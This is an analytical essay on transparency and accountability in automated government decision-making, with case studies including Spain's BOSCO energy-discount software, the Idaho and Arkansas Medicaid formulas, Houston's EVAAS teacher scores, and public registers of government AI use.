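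Petter Johansson and other psychologists later showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

Psychologists dispute how much such results show. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson argued that several of the supporting experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one showed that people did have access to their mental processes. Choosing between faces is also a quick judgement of taste, and an official with a file and a list of legal criteria may have better insight into her reasons. The experiments establish that a sincere explanation can be false, but an overseer can't learn from them how often officials' explanations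 are false.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that even judges' written reasons deserve some suspicion. A judge may settle on what seems a fair outcome and then search the precedents for support. She can list the factors behind a sentence and the weight she gave to each, but she cannot show how she arrived at those weights. Appeals are a limited remedy, because higher courts interfere with a judge's discretion only on narrow grounds and are reluctant to overturn her view of whether a witness was telling the truth. Often the appeal court must first give permission to appeal.

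### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people who demand to see the inner workings of software apply a double standard. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by the beliefs and desires that make sense of what it does. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends want to hear about the house, not her neurons. The law likewise requires officials to give reasons and has never required them to explain how their brains work.

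They would therefore ask software for the same sort of explanation, such as which factors counted most towards the result. A stricter rule might force hospitals and courts to use simpler but less accurate systems. They think the standard of openness should depend on the stakes for both people and machines, so someone who can send an army to war owes the public more openness than someone who makes minor decisions. But they accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

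*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) also avoids a double standard, but starts from the harm opaque decisions do. It argues that such decisions can threaten a person's autonomy, her ability to direct her own life, whether a human or a machine makes them.

Defenders of a double standard reply that design sometimes matters more than reasons. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle to the stability software on its Boeing 737 Max and the software pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that the design relied so heavily on one sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply leaves that out. Similarly, in the Australian cancellations, "You had no reasonable excuse" was an intelligible reason for stopping someone's payment, but it concealed that the software was still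 applying the old law.

The same philosophers add that people can read and change a program far more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for how the program works and should expect more of it. The philosophers also doubt that every system can give the kind of reasons Zerilli and colleagues want. A neural network may combine its inputs into quantities that match no human concept, and a list of reasons would then at best approximate what the network did.

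Zerilli and colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody in explainable AI who had argued that algorithmic tools could be more transparent than people, but Felten has argued nearly that. His argument is usually used to defend automation, but it also supports the double standard of demanding more transparency from software than from officials. If overseers can inspect and re-run software with reasonable effort, they have good reason to insist on doing so, even though they could never ask the same of an official.

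Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify who the overseer is. A claimant usually needs a short reason that she can respond to, and a description of the code would not help her much, though an auditor may need the code. Zerilli and colleagues themselves observe that an explanation can suit one audience and be useless to another, so it is odd to set a single level of explanation for everybody.

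In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but he thinks machines still need more scrutiny because their hidden processes are less familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people's prejudices are fairly predictable. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and might discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for.

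The asylum figures weaken the claim that human decision-making is uniform, since two judges in the same building had very different records. But Hill is right that overseers know roughly what to suspect in a person. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought to check judges' gender and careers, and both mattered. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has fewer clues about what to check.

### Questioning, shaming, retraining and dismissing

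Another reason for treating machines more strictly is that a program doesn't fear the consequences of its decisions. An official may behave better because she knows an overseer can question her, shame her, have her retrained or get her dismissed. Zerilli and colleagues are unconvinced, arguing that people need such incentives because their motives can lead them astray, while a machine has no motives to correct.

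This reply leaves out the officials and vendors who decide what to buy, how to test it and what to keep secret. Cofone and Strandburg's argument applies to all of them. Sanctions also discourage carelessness, which was a greater problem in Colorado than bad motives. Still, whether people are easier to correct than programs is partly a factual question, and the American judges provide some evidence.

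Questioning an official may do some good even if her answer is inaccurate. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, participants tended to keep choosing the face they had mistakenly defended. Some philosophers infer that giving a reason commits people to acting on it later. An official who says she rejected one applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then accepts another with even less. A program that generates explanations for a separate model's decisions does not affect what that model decides later. Questioning an official mainly benefits later applicants, however, and the one she rejected may still have a false explanation.

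Publicity and retraining have had modest results. TRAC began publishing each immigration judge's record in 2006, which let judges compare their denial rates with their colleagues' for the first time. The courts also increased training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that disparities between judges had narrowed somewhat by 2009 but had widened markedly by 2016, after a growing backlog led managers to focus on speed.

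Disability judges followed a similar course. The variation between them fell by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, which officials credited to training and quality reviews. In 2016 the agency cut back two of its five types of review because it needed the staff to deal with claims. Correcting people takes continual effort, whereas once somebody notices and fixes a fault in a program, it stays fixed until the program or the law changes.

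Dismissal is a stronger sanction, but its effect depends on who controls it. Disability judges work independently of their agency's managers, which makes their performance harder to manage. In 2017, one judge was sentenced to prison for helping a lawyer fraudulently obtain benefits for thousands of people. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported six years earlier that he approved nearly every claim.

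Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the government can remove them. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 who were fired or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 financial years, equal to about 38% of the number employed at the end of 2024. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the administration has removed judges who granted asylum at high rates. Senior officials also told newly hired judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances, according to a Bloomberg Law report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project in *Immigration judges pushed to deny asylum in new training*.

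In June 2026 judges denied 94% of asylum cases. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Fear of dismissal cannot explain all of this, because grant rates began to fall under the previous administration and also depend on policy and on which cases reach the courts.

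These judges are answerable to the government that employs them, but that does not necessarily make them more answerable to applicants, who cannot dismiss anyone and who need a judge willing to find in their favour when the law requires it. Likewise, an agency can withdraw a program or dismiss the manager who bought it, but a claimant cannot make it do either.

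## Finding out that a machine was used

When an immigration judge refuses an asylum claim, the applicant knows that a judge decided it, and usually which one. Someone whose claim has passed through software may know only the result. She can't ask for the program's rules, or for its record of her case, until she learns that one was used. She might learn this from a notice, a public register of government systems, or a request for an agency's records.

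### Notice to the person affected

A notice is the most useful way for a claimant to learn that a machine was used, because it concerns her own case and can reach her while she still has time to object. European data protection law requires organisations to tell people about purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. But if an official reads a risk score and then makes the decision herself, this duty may not apply, and the claimant may never hear about the score. Britain's safeguards for solely automated decisions have a similar limit.

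Australia has chosen a broader test. Under amendments to its Privacy Act that are due to take effect in December 2026, an agency's privacy policy must describe the kinds of significant decisions in which a computer program plays a substantial and direct part, even if a person makes the final choice. Because a privacy policy is general, a claimant can learn from it that the agency uses software for decisions like hers, but not what the software did in her case. In July 2026 Australia also moved towards a federal framework for automated decisions.

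American federal agencies must report their uses of AI each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions they must answer. If a system is in full use and the agency considers it high-impact, OMB asks whether people can appeal its outcome. OMB does not ask, about any system, whether the agency tells people that it was used. An agency could therefore truthfully report an appeal process that people have no reason to use because they don't know a system was involved.

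### Canada's visa applicants

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what the government published about this system with what applicants said on Reddit. In some cases the software decides by itself that an applicant is eligible. An officer still checks whether anything else bars the applicant from entering Canada, and only officers can refuse applications.

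The government put two documents about the system on its open-data website. One is an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that federal agencies must complete for automated decision systems. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about how the agency has reduced them, but only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written answer. The department's answers gave the system an impact level of 2 out of 4, or "moderate", and described its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department also reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but has not published many of these materials.

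The other document is a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Anyone who found these documents could learn that a machine was sorting visa applications, that it could not refuse people, and what type of model it used. But the assessment gives little detail about which facts the model considers or what makes an application complex. The department also doesn't show officers the rules or the software's analysis. This should protect them from automation bias, but it means the officer handling a case can't tell the applicant how the software treated it.

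The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic and studied the groups about temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the total. Applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their bank balances, family circumstances and waiting times. One described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stopover and reported having C$1,500. An officer refused him, partly because his finances were "insufficient". Another person wondered whether having an American visa would speed things up. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with his family, and how much money to show in his account.

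Das and colleagues conclude that the government's disclosures allow institutions to audit the system but do little to help applicants understand the decisions on their applications. Applicants' Reddit posts support this, but they are weaker evidence about automation. The applicants rarely discussed algorithms. Many wanted to know why they had been refused, and officers made those decisions. The study has no posts from before the department introduced the software, and applicants might have wondered how much money was enough even without it. The researchers also don't treat Reddit users as representative.

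### Public registers

A register can help people who never received a notice, if they think to look at it. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in the register.

One of the researchers labelled recurring patterns in the entries, and the team then revised the labels together and sorted them under three headings covering the algorithm, the procedures around it, and the discretion of the staff who use it. They also recorded what was missing, for example when the entry for a working system didn't mention possible errors. Such coding depends on judgement, and the team did not calculate how often different coders agreed. They studied only what agencies had written about the systems, so their results can't show how well the systems work.

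A typical entry describes what the system does, who uses it, who built it, where its data comes from and whether it is in use. About 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in use. About 21% used personal information, but 24% of entries did not specify what data the system used. Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems.

Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems, but many can still affect the public. One picks out "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another looks for employment insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would make no difference. Both are labelled as internal, so a claimant who skipped entries with that label would miss them.

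The entries contain much less information about how people use the systems. Few describe how staff are trained, and many do not mention that the software can be wrong. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, and uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But its entry has almost nothing about how officers review the results. A traveller who read the entry could not tell whether a flag requires an officer to stop her or is only a suggestion.

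The register covers 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the Canadian government. Some of the others may not use AI, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. The apparent absence of a tool called Chinook is more troubling. Das and colleagues did not find it in the register, though they allow that it may be listed under another name. Immigration officers have used Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications for quick reading, and lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals are generic. The immigration department says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions.

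An applicant who wants to know if an officer read her whole file has little reason to care whether Chinook counts as AI. A register that covers only AI may leave out coded-rule systems, such as the one that unlawfully cancelled people's payments in Australia. These systems can do as much harm as a scoring model, and the people they affect have as much reason to know about them.

The American inventory is much larger. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), it lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818. GovExec (2026) reports that 445 are high-impact and that the full list was last updated on 14 April 2026. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research are exempt. Other agencies can withhold an entry if the law allows it, but not to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

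Some entries in the inventory would be useful to the people affected. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the federal health department. They search for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An organisation that has lost a grant could now ask whether one of these tools had flagged it. Critics can also use the inventory, as Sanders and Schneier (2026) did in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* to object to plans to give sensitive government functions to AI.

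Agencies have some control over how much they disclose, because they decide which of their uses are high-impact. The test is whether the AI is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies had to make high-impact uses meet minimum safety practices by April 2026 or end those uses, and some removed the label from entries around that time. In 110 cases, an agency had presumed a use was high-impact and then decided it was not. Many agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

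This makes a practical difference, because agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems in full use. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Her test would also be better for claimants, since officials can always say they relied mainly on something else.

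Britain's test is closer to Friedler's. Central government departments are supposed to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. This duty is broad, but departments have been slow to comply. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the lack of progress.

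Changes over time are also hard to follow in a register. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but it said the increase came mostly from a change in what it reported. Global Government Forum says the whole inventory grew by 105%, while FedScoop says nearly 70%, apparently because they used different totals for 2024. Some agencies don't maintain the identification numbers that readers need to track a system after its name changes. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its precautions than the year before, but she could not tell whether it had dropped the precautions or just stopped describing them.

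### Records requests

Someone who finds nothing in a register can ask the agency for documents under a freedom-of-information law. These documents can contain much more detail than a register entry. Citron, for example, used Colorado's open-records law to get the notes that revealed more than 900 incorrect rules.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests to public bodies in 23 American states, asking about six well-known prediction programs. They almost never received enough information to understand the policy choices in a program or judge whether it was fair. Some refusals relied on excessive claims of trade secrecy. But Brauneis and Goodman thought missing records were a bigger obstacle, and recommended that governments create proper records of what their algorithms are for and how well they work.

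Brauneis and Goodman also knew which programs to ask about. A claimant who only suspects that software was used must ask a vaguer question. If the agency finds nothing, she may not know whether there was no software or she used the wrong name for it. For example, an applicant who asked Canada's immigration department about its "AI" might not be told about Chinook.

More recent work in Canada has found similar problems. Joanna Redden used freedom-of-information requests to study how the government was adopting large-scale data systems. Das and colleagues write that her research and related studies found scattered documentation and little voluntary disclosure. They also cite a check by the Starling Centre at Western University, which keeps its own list of automated tools used by Canadian governments. The check found that only 4% of 303 tools had a government assessment the public could read.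 Some of the others may not have needed one, and some agencies may have completed an assessment without publishing it, but an outsider would have to send a request to find out.

Requests can also take a long time. In July 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* database, a man asked the European Commission for documents about a university's spending on a cancer project. The Commission found ten documents, refused to release any of them, and did not answer his challenge to the refusal. He received most of what he wanted in May 2026, after the Ombudsman had intervened. The case did not involve automated decisions, so people who ask about human decisions can face the same delay. But ten months is likely to be too long for a claimant who needs the documents for an appeal.

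### Use that the agency does not know about

Notices, registers and records requests all depend on the agency knowing that someone used a machine. Now that anyone can open a chatbot, the agency doesn't always know. In October 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to keep better track of AI use by the outside experts who evaluate applications for EU funds (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026).

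Her inquiry began with a Polish company that had applied unsuccessfully for an EU innovation grant. The company suspected that the experts had used AI to prepare their reviews, and worried that they had given its confidential information to a chatbot. The agency that runs the programme contacted the experts and established that some had used AI to edit their reviews and research background information, according to a letter the European Ombudsman sent the agency in February 2026. Anjinho considered the agency's explanation of its evaluation reasonable, and did not investigate that part of the complaint. But she asked whether the agency ever checked for AI use on its own initiative, or only when somebody complained.

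The Commission has since specified that experts may use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document that use. The European Ombudsman welcomed this but noted that experts have to hand over the documentation only if someone complains about their use of AI. An applicant therefore has to suspect that an expert used AI before anyone will look at the records that could confirm it. The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission find a way for experts to supply the records without waiting for a complaint.

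Her suggestion would help with experts who are open about what they do, but less with one who had let a chatbot write the whole assessment, since he would have good reason not to record it. Stricter rules have the same weakness. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to use an AI summary instead of reading a proposal, or to ask AI to judge its merits, even if the model runs on their own computer. They may use AI to polish their language. But a polished review and a generated one can look much alike, so the Council may have to rely on the reviewer's word.

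An official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) said that more than three-quarters of a group of major federal agencies each gave at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot in 2025, according to FedScoop. OMB's rules let an agency group common uses of commercial AI together in its AI inventory, including drafting documents and summarising long reports, as long as they aren't high-impact. A claimant could find out from the inventory that a department's staff use AI to summarise documents, but not that an officer used it to summarise her file.

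### Informal practice in human decisions

Officials have always had help that claimants didn't know about. They could ask a colleague what to do, copy the wording of an earlier refusal or follow a rule of thumb that everyone in the office knew. No government publishes a register of these habits. The Dutch officers who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew were applying such a rule, and a student who read the official regulations might not have found it.

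A claimant who knows that an official made the decision can at least ask the official about any habits that influenced it, although the official may not be aware of them all. If the official secretly used a chatbot, the claimant can still ask about it but may not think to. If software made the decision alone and nobody told the claimant, the claimant may not even know whom to ask.

Governments that disclose their software may tell the public more about it than they ever did about their staff. The entry for Fuzzy Search is inadequate, but a traveller can learn from it that the system exists and uses 28 banks of personal information. She could then name the system in a records request. If an experienced border officer stops her because of a hunch about people who travel with very little luggage, she has no such entry to consult.

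## Reading the rules inside the system

An overseer who knows that an agency used software can ask to see the software's rules and compare them with the law. How much she learns depends on the kind of system and on whether secrecy is the only obstacle.

### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or government may deliberately keep a system secret, the reader may lack the technical skill to understand it, or it may be a machine-learning model that even an expert can't understand because of its scale and the way it works. Disclosure removes only the secrecy. A claimant who can't read code can look for someone who can, but no amount of training would let a person follow every step of a large neural network.

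The usual obstacles to reading the rules in a coded-rule system are secrecy and lack of skill. Even if there are too many rules to keep in mind, a trained reader interested in widows' pensions can search for the rules about widows.

Scoring models vary more. Some are spreadsheets with a few weights, which an accountant could follow once the agency released them. Others are neural networks, which are still hard to understand after they are released. All three obstacles can apply to a language model. The vendor may not release it, few officials know how it works, and even its developers cannot find the rule by which it would classify a claim.

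### One phrase, two programs

Spain gives a discount on electricity bills, the *bono social*, to people it classes as vulnerable. According to the *Preguntas frecuentes* (FAQ) page of MITECO, the ministry in charge of energy, pensioners on the minimum pension can qualify if their other income totals no more than €500 a year.

A programmer has to decide whether "aggregate" covers all of one person's other income or all the other income in the household. Suppose Ana and Luis are married and both receive the minimum pension. Ana earns another €300 a year in interest, and Luis earns €300 from renting out a parking space. If the program compares each person's other income with €500, both pass and the couple get the discount. If it adds up the household's other income first, it compares €600 with €500 and refuses them.

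Either program would run smoothly and give the same answer every time. The programmer would have chosen an interpretation, perhaps without realizing it. This is different from a coding mistake, such as writing "less than €500" and so excluding a pensioner with exactly €500.

A reader who finds the line of code can see which interpretation he chose, but she still needs a lawyer or a judge to tell her whether it is right. The Dutch students needed an administrative court, which rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules written into the software. But Ana and Luis have only a refusal, so they do not know there is an interpretation to dispute.

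An official would find the word just as ambiguous. She might read it one way for Ana and Luis and another way for the next couple, and nobody could look up her reading unless she wrote it down.

### Spain's energy discount

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for the discount. An electricity company enters the details of the applicant and her household, and BOSCO checks them against official databases. The company then sees a green or a red flag, which it has to follow. BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check. An applicant who gets a red flag learns that she does not meet the conditions, but not which one she failed.

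The program went into use in November 2017, just after the government had tightened the conditions for the discount and told everyone who already had it to reapply by the end of 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, an article about the dispute that followed, reports that close to 1.5 million people had qualified by that date and more than half a million had been refused. Many of the refusals may have been correct.

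Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public institutions, had helped create a website that guided people through the application. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), it then received dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly turned down. In September 2018 it asked the ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code, the instructions that programmers write for a computer. The ministry did not reply, and Spain's transparency council later told it to release everything except the code.

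The ministry handed over two documents. One described what BOSCO was supposed to do, and the other listed types of applicant and how the program would respond to them. With these and the callers' stories, Civio worked out that BOSCO was refusing eligible people. For example, a widowed pensioner with an income above the general limit might still qualify because of her pension, but BOSCO rejected her if she had applied on the basis of income. Civio also found that the program asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require.

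Civio had found these errors without seeing any code, which helped the government's case. In 2021, the judge who first heard the dispute thought the two documents already let people see how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. He added that a refused applicant could go to court, which would apply the law to decide whether she qualified, regardless of the software's result. Civio lost, and it lost its appeal in April 2024.

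Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned both decisions on 11 September 2025, almost seven years after Civio's request. The court held in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) that Civio was entitled to the source code, because a description of a program does not let anyone check exactly whether its instructions follow the law. It also took into account that BOSCO gave refused applicants no reasons, that automation multiplies every error, and that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

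The government had objected that it owned the copyright to BOSCO. The judges agreed but gave this little weight, because copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment, and the state had written it to carry out a public duty.

The security objection was more serious. Government experts warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw unknown to its developers and use it to access databases that record people's disabilities and whether they are victims of gender violence. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that disclosure increases this risk. But disclosure does so for any program, so the argument would justify keeping all government code secret. The judges added that outside readers may find flaws in time for the government to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

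Civio had offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision. This would have addressed much of the security concern, because checking the €500 limit doesn't require seeing how BOSCO connects to the tax agency. The first judge refused to consider the offer because Civio had made it too late, and the final ruling covered the whole program.

The judges said that transparency may sometimes require access to code, so another agency can still argue that its case is different. They also suggested that the ministry could forbid Civio to share the code or require it to keep the contents confidential. A reader who accepted such terms could check the program, but might not be able to show a refused applicant the line of code that led to her refusal. AlgorithmWatch reports that officials in Germany let one person read the code of a ministry's auditing tool only on a screen in the ministry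 building.

The Spanish government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's report on its work that year. Civio has published the two earlier documents online, with the rest of the case file, in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

### Home-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

Medicaid, a federal programme, pays for home care for disabled and elderly Americans. Each state sets its own rules for who is eligible and how much care they receive, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*, a comparison of five states' algorithms.

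In Idaho, an assessor questioned adults with developmental disabilities and entered the answers in an Excel spreadsheet, which calculated how much each person could spend on care that year. The state changed the formula in July 2011, and many budgets fell. Courthouse News reports that a benchmark budget dropped from $54,965 to $24,476. When people asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials said that this was a trade secret, according to an interview published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The ACLU's Idaho branch represented the claimants in the resulting case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit, a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

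Idaho had changed the formula's variables, weights and constant, according to the legal research service Midpage's summary of a 2015 appeal. Suppose the old formula gave everyone $10,000 plus $500 for each point on a scale of need, and the new one gives $8,000 plus $300 a point. A woman with 60 points drops from $40,000 to $26,000, although her needs have not changed. She could see why if she had both formulas, but Idaho's notices gave only the new amount.

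She could not tell from the formula whether $300 a point was enough. That depended on the past cases the state had used to set its weights, and many of Idaho's records were unreliable. Her lawyers needed those records as well as the spreadsheet. She might also want to know how the assessor had turned her answers into points. Idaho later asked the court to let it withhold the manual for one of its assessments because the publisher did not allow people to see it. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a judge refused and said that keeping the manual from people even during their appeals "defies logic".

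One court order restored more than $16 million in assistance to the claimants, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. But replacing the formula proved harder than exposing it. In a settlement that the court approved in 2016, Idaho promised to develop a new system. By 2024 it still had not introduced a fair one, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court appointed an outside expert to speed up the work.

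Arkansas adopted its formula in January 2016, when it merged two home-care programmes, according to its Department of Human Services. The formula sorted people into groups based on their answers to an assessment and gave each group a number of hours of care. A spokesperson said some people's care would change because the new assessment was "much more objective", according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. In a 2016 order, the federal judge D.P. Marshall noted that the state had cut the care of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Ledgerwood also brought a separate case in the state courts, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

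The litigation revealed mistakes in the program. The company that installed it had used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and someone had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from automated systems, small changes in the answers could also produce very different results.

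These mistakes support the Spanish judges' view that a description is not enough. Someone who read only a description of how the formula was supposed to account for diabetes would have had no reason to suspect that the installed program left it out. To find the mistake, she would have had to read the program or recalculate people's hours by hand. Before 2016, when nurses set the hours, a nurse who forgot about diabetes would have harmed only her own patients, but nobody could have discovered her mistake by opening a file.

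Once the formula was public, politicians could argue about it too. The formula covered about 8,000 people when a state judge banned it in May 2018 for lack of public notice, according to the Associated Press (2018). The federal Medicaid agency refused to let nurses use their own judgment instead, because it considered this too subjective, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. So the department put the formula before the legislature as a proposed rule. Disabled people testified that it had left them with too little care, and the public health committees of both houses recommended rejecting it. Another panel let it through, but its chairman, Kim Hammer, said it was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The kind of public hearing that Citron thought automation had bypassed took place more than two years after the cuts.

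### A secret score in Houston

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a model that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results, and used the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The model belonged to a private company, SAS, which treated the code as a trade secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information he received.

The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal court allowed its due process claim to go to trial (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*). The judge observed that anything from a typing error to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because rerunning the model for one teacher could change other teachers' scores.

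The judge did not expect SAS to reveal its secret. If the teachers won, he thought, the district should stop dismissing people based on secret scores. The two sides settled later that year. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not check them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The Houston approach may be the better solution when a private company owns the system. The Spanish judges could discount the copyright in BOSCO because the state had no market to protect, but SAS sells its model to other customers. The Houston approach lets a vendor keep its code secret, but an agency that wants to dismiss people has to buy a different system. The drawback is that the teachers never learned whether their old scores were right.

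### Writing the law as code

Anyone checking a program like BOSCO has to match each part of the code with the law it is meant to apply, and the two may be organised quite differently. Catala, a programming language developed at Inria, a French public research institute, is designed to keep the code and the law together. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute side by side, copying each article into the file and writing the code for it directly underneath.

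Statutes often state a general rule in one article and its exceptions in others. In most programming languages, the programmer has to merge them into one chain of conditions and may lose an exception in the process, as in Citron's example of food stamps. The programming language Catala lets the programmer write the general rule and each exception separately, below the article it comes from, and applies an exception wherever its conditions are met. Denis Merigoux and the other researchers behind Catala tried it on France's family benefits and found a bug in the government's official calculator.

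A lawyer for Ana and Luis could use such a file to find the article containing the word "aggregate" and read the line below it. In Australia in 2022, a department that had written its software this way could also have found the article in which "must" had become "may" and seen which lines to change, if someone had thought to look.

Writing a rule in Catala cannot determine which of two interpretations of "aggregate" is correct, and no programming language can turn "reasonable excuse" into a calculation. The method also takes up lawyers' time, which an agency may prefer to use elsewhere.

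Some people go further and regard the code as the law itself. Civio came close to this when it argued that BOSCO's code was the real regulation for each applicant. Spanish law excludes regulations from copyright, so on that argument nobody could have owned the code. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed and treated BOSCO as a tool for checking conditions set by law. Civio's description fits what happens to most applicants, since the electricity company has to follow the flag. But the judges' view protects people better when the program is wrong, because if the code were the law, refusing the widow would have been correct.

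### What a proof can establish

A careful reader can still miss a mistake in a long program. Agencies can test the program with invented cases, but there are too many possible households to try them all. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property whatever information it receives.

For BOSCO, one such property might be that no pensioner couple gets a green flag if their combined other income is more than €500. The proof would work from the structure of the program instead of checking every possible couple. Suppose the program can give a couple a green flag only after it has added up this income and found that the total is €500 or less. Then no couple with a higher total can get one. In practice such proofs have many more steps, and another program checks each of them.

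Proofs like this used to be too expensive for most agencies. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years of expert work. Language models can now write some proofs of this kind, which should make them cheaper. Many proofs concern security, such as whether a program can crash with a memory error, and programmers largely agree on what a memory error is.

Legal properties are harder to state. To prove that a program follows the law, someone must first translate the law into a precise property, and she has to interpret "aggregate" just as the programmer did. If she takes it to mean the household's income, she can prove that the program correctly refuses Ana and Luis. If a court later rules that each person has a separate limit, the refusal will be unlawful even though the proof is still valid. Similarly, a proof that Australia's software followed the law of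 2018 would have stayed valid after Parliament changed that law.

A proof can still make an overseer's work easier, because the property it proves is usually much shorter than the program. A judge who could not read BOSCO's code could read one sentence about combined income and decide whether it matches the law. Some useful properties involve no disputed words, for example that every refusal produces a notice. But a judge who relies on the proof also needs to know that the agency ran the verified program, which cryptographic methods can help establish.

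### Publishing a model's weights

A scoring model or a language model may contain no line of code that corresponds to an article of the law. Publishing the model means publishing the weights it learned from past data, which are only numbers.

A short list of weights is useful, as the Idaho example shows, but it does not reveal whether the past cases were a fair guide. Busuioc describes how a model might wrongly label a neighbourhood as high in crime. The police then send more patrols there and make more arrests, which become data for the next version of the model. If the model has a weight for that neighbourhood, the weight will probably go up, and someone reading it cannot tell whether there is more crime or only more police.

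A reader learns even less from the weights of a neural network. The network combines its inputs through many layers of calculation, so there is usually no single weight for income or for being a widow. A large language model, which is also a neural network, might have 100 billion weights. Reading one every second without stopping would take more than 3,000 years, and the reader would still not know how the model treats widows. This problem remains even when developers let anyone download the weights, as some already do. Published weights are useful mainly because outsiders can run the model themselves and test its answers.

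An agency can also publish the instructions it gives a language model, which are written in ordinary words that anybody can read. But a language model may not follow its instructions, whereas a computer executes BOSCO's code exactly as written. If New York had instructed its MyCity chatbot to answer in accordance with labour law, someone reading that instruction would not have guessed that the chatbot would get the law on tips wrong.

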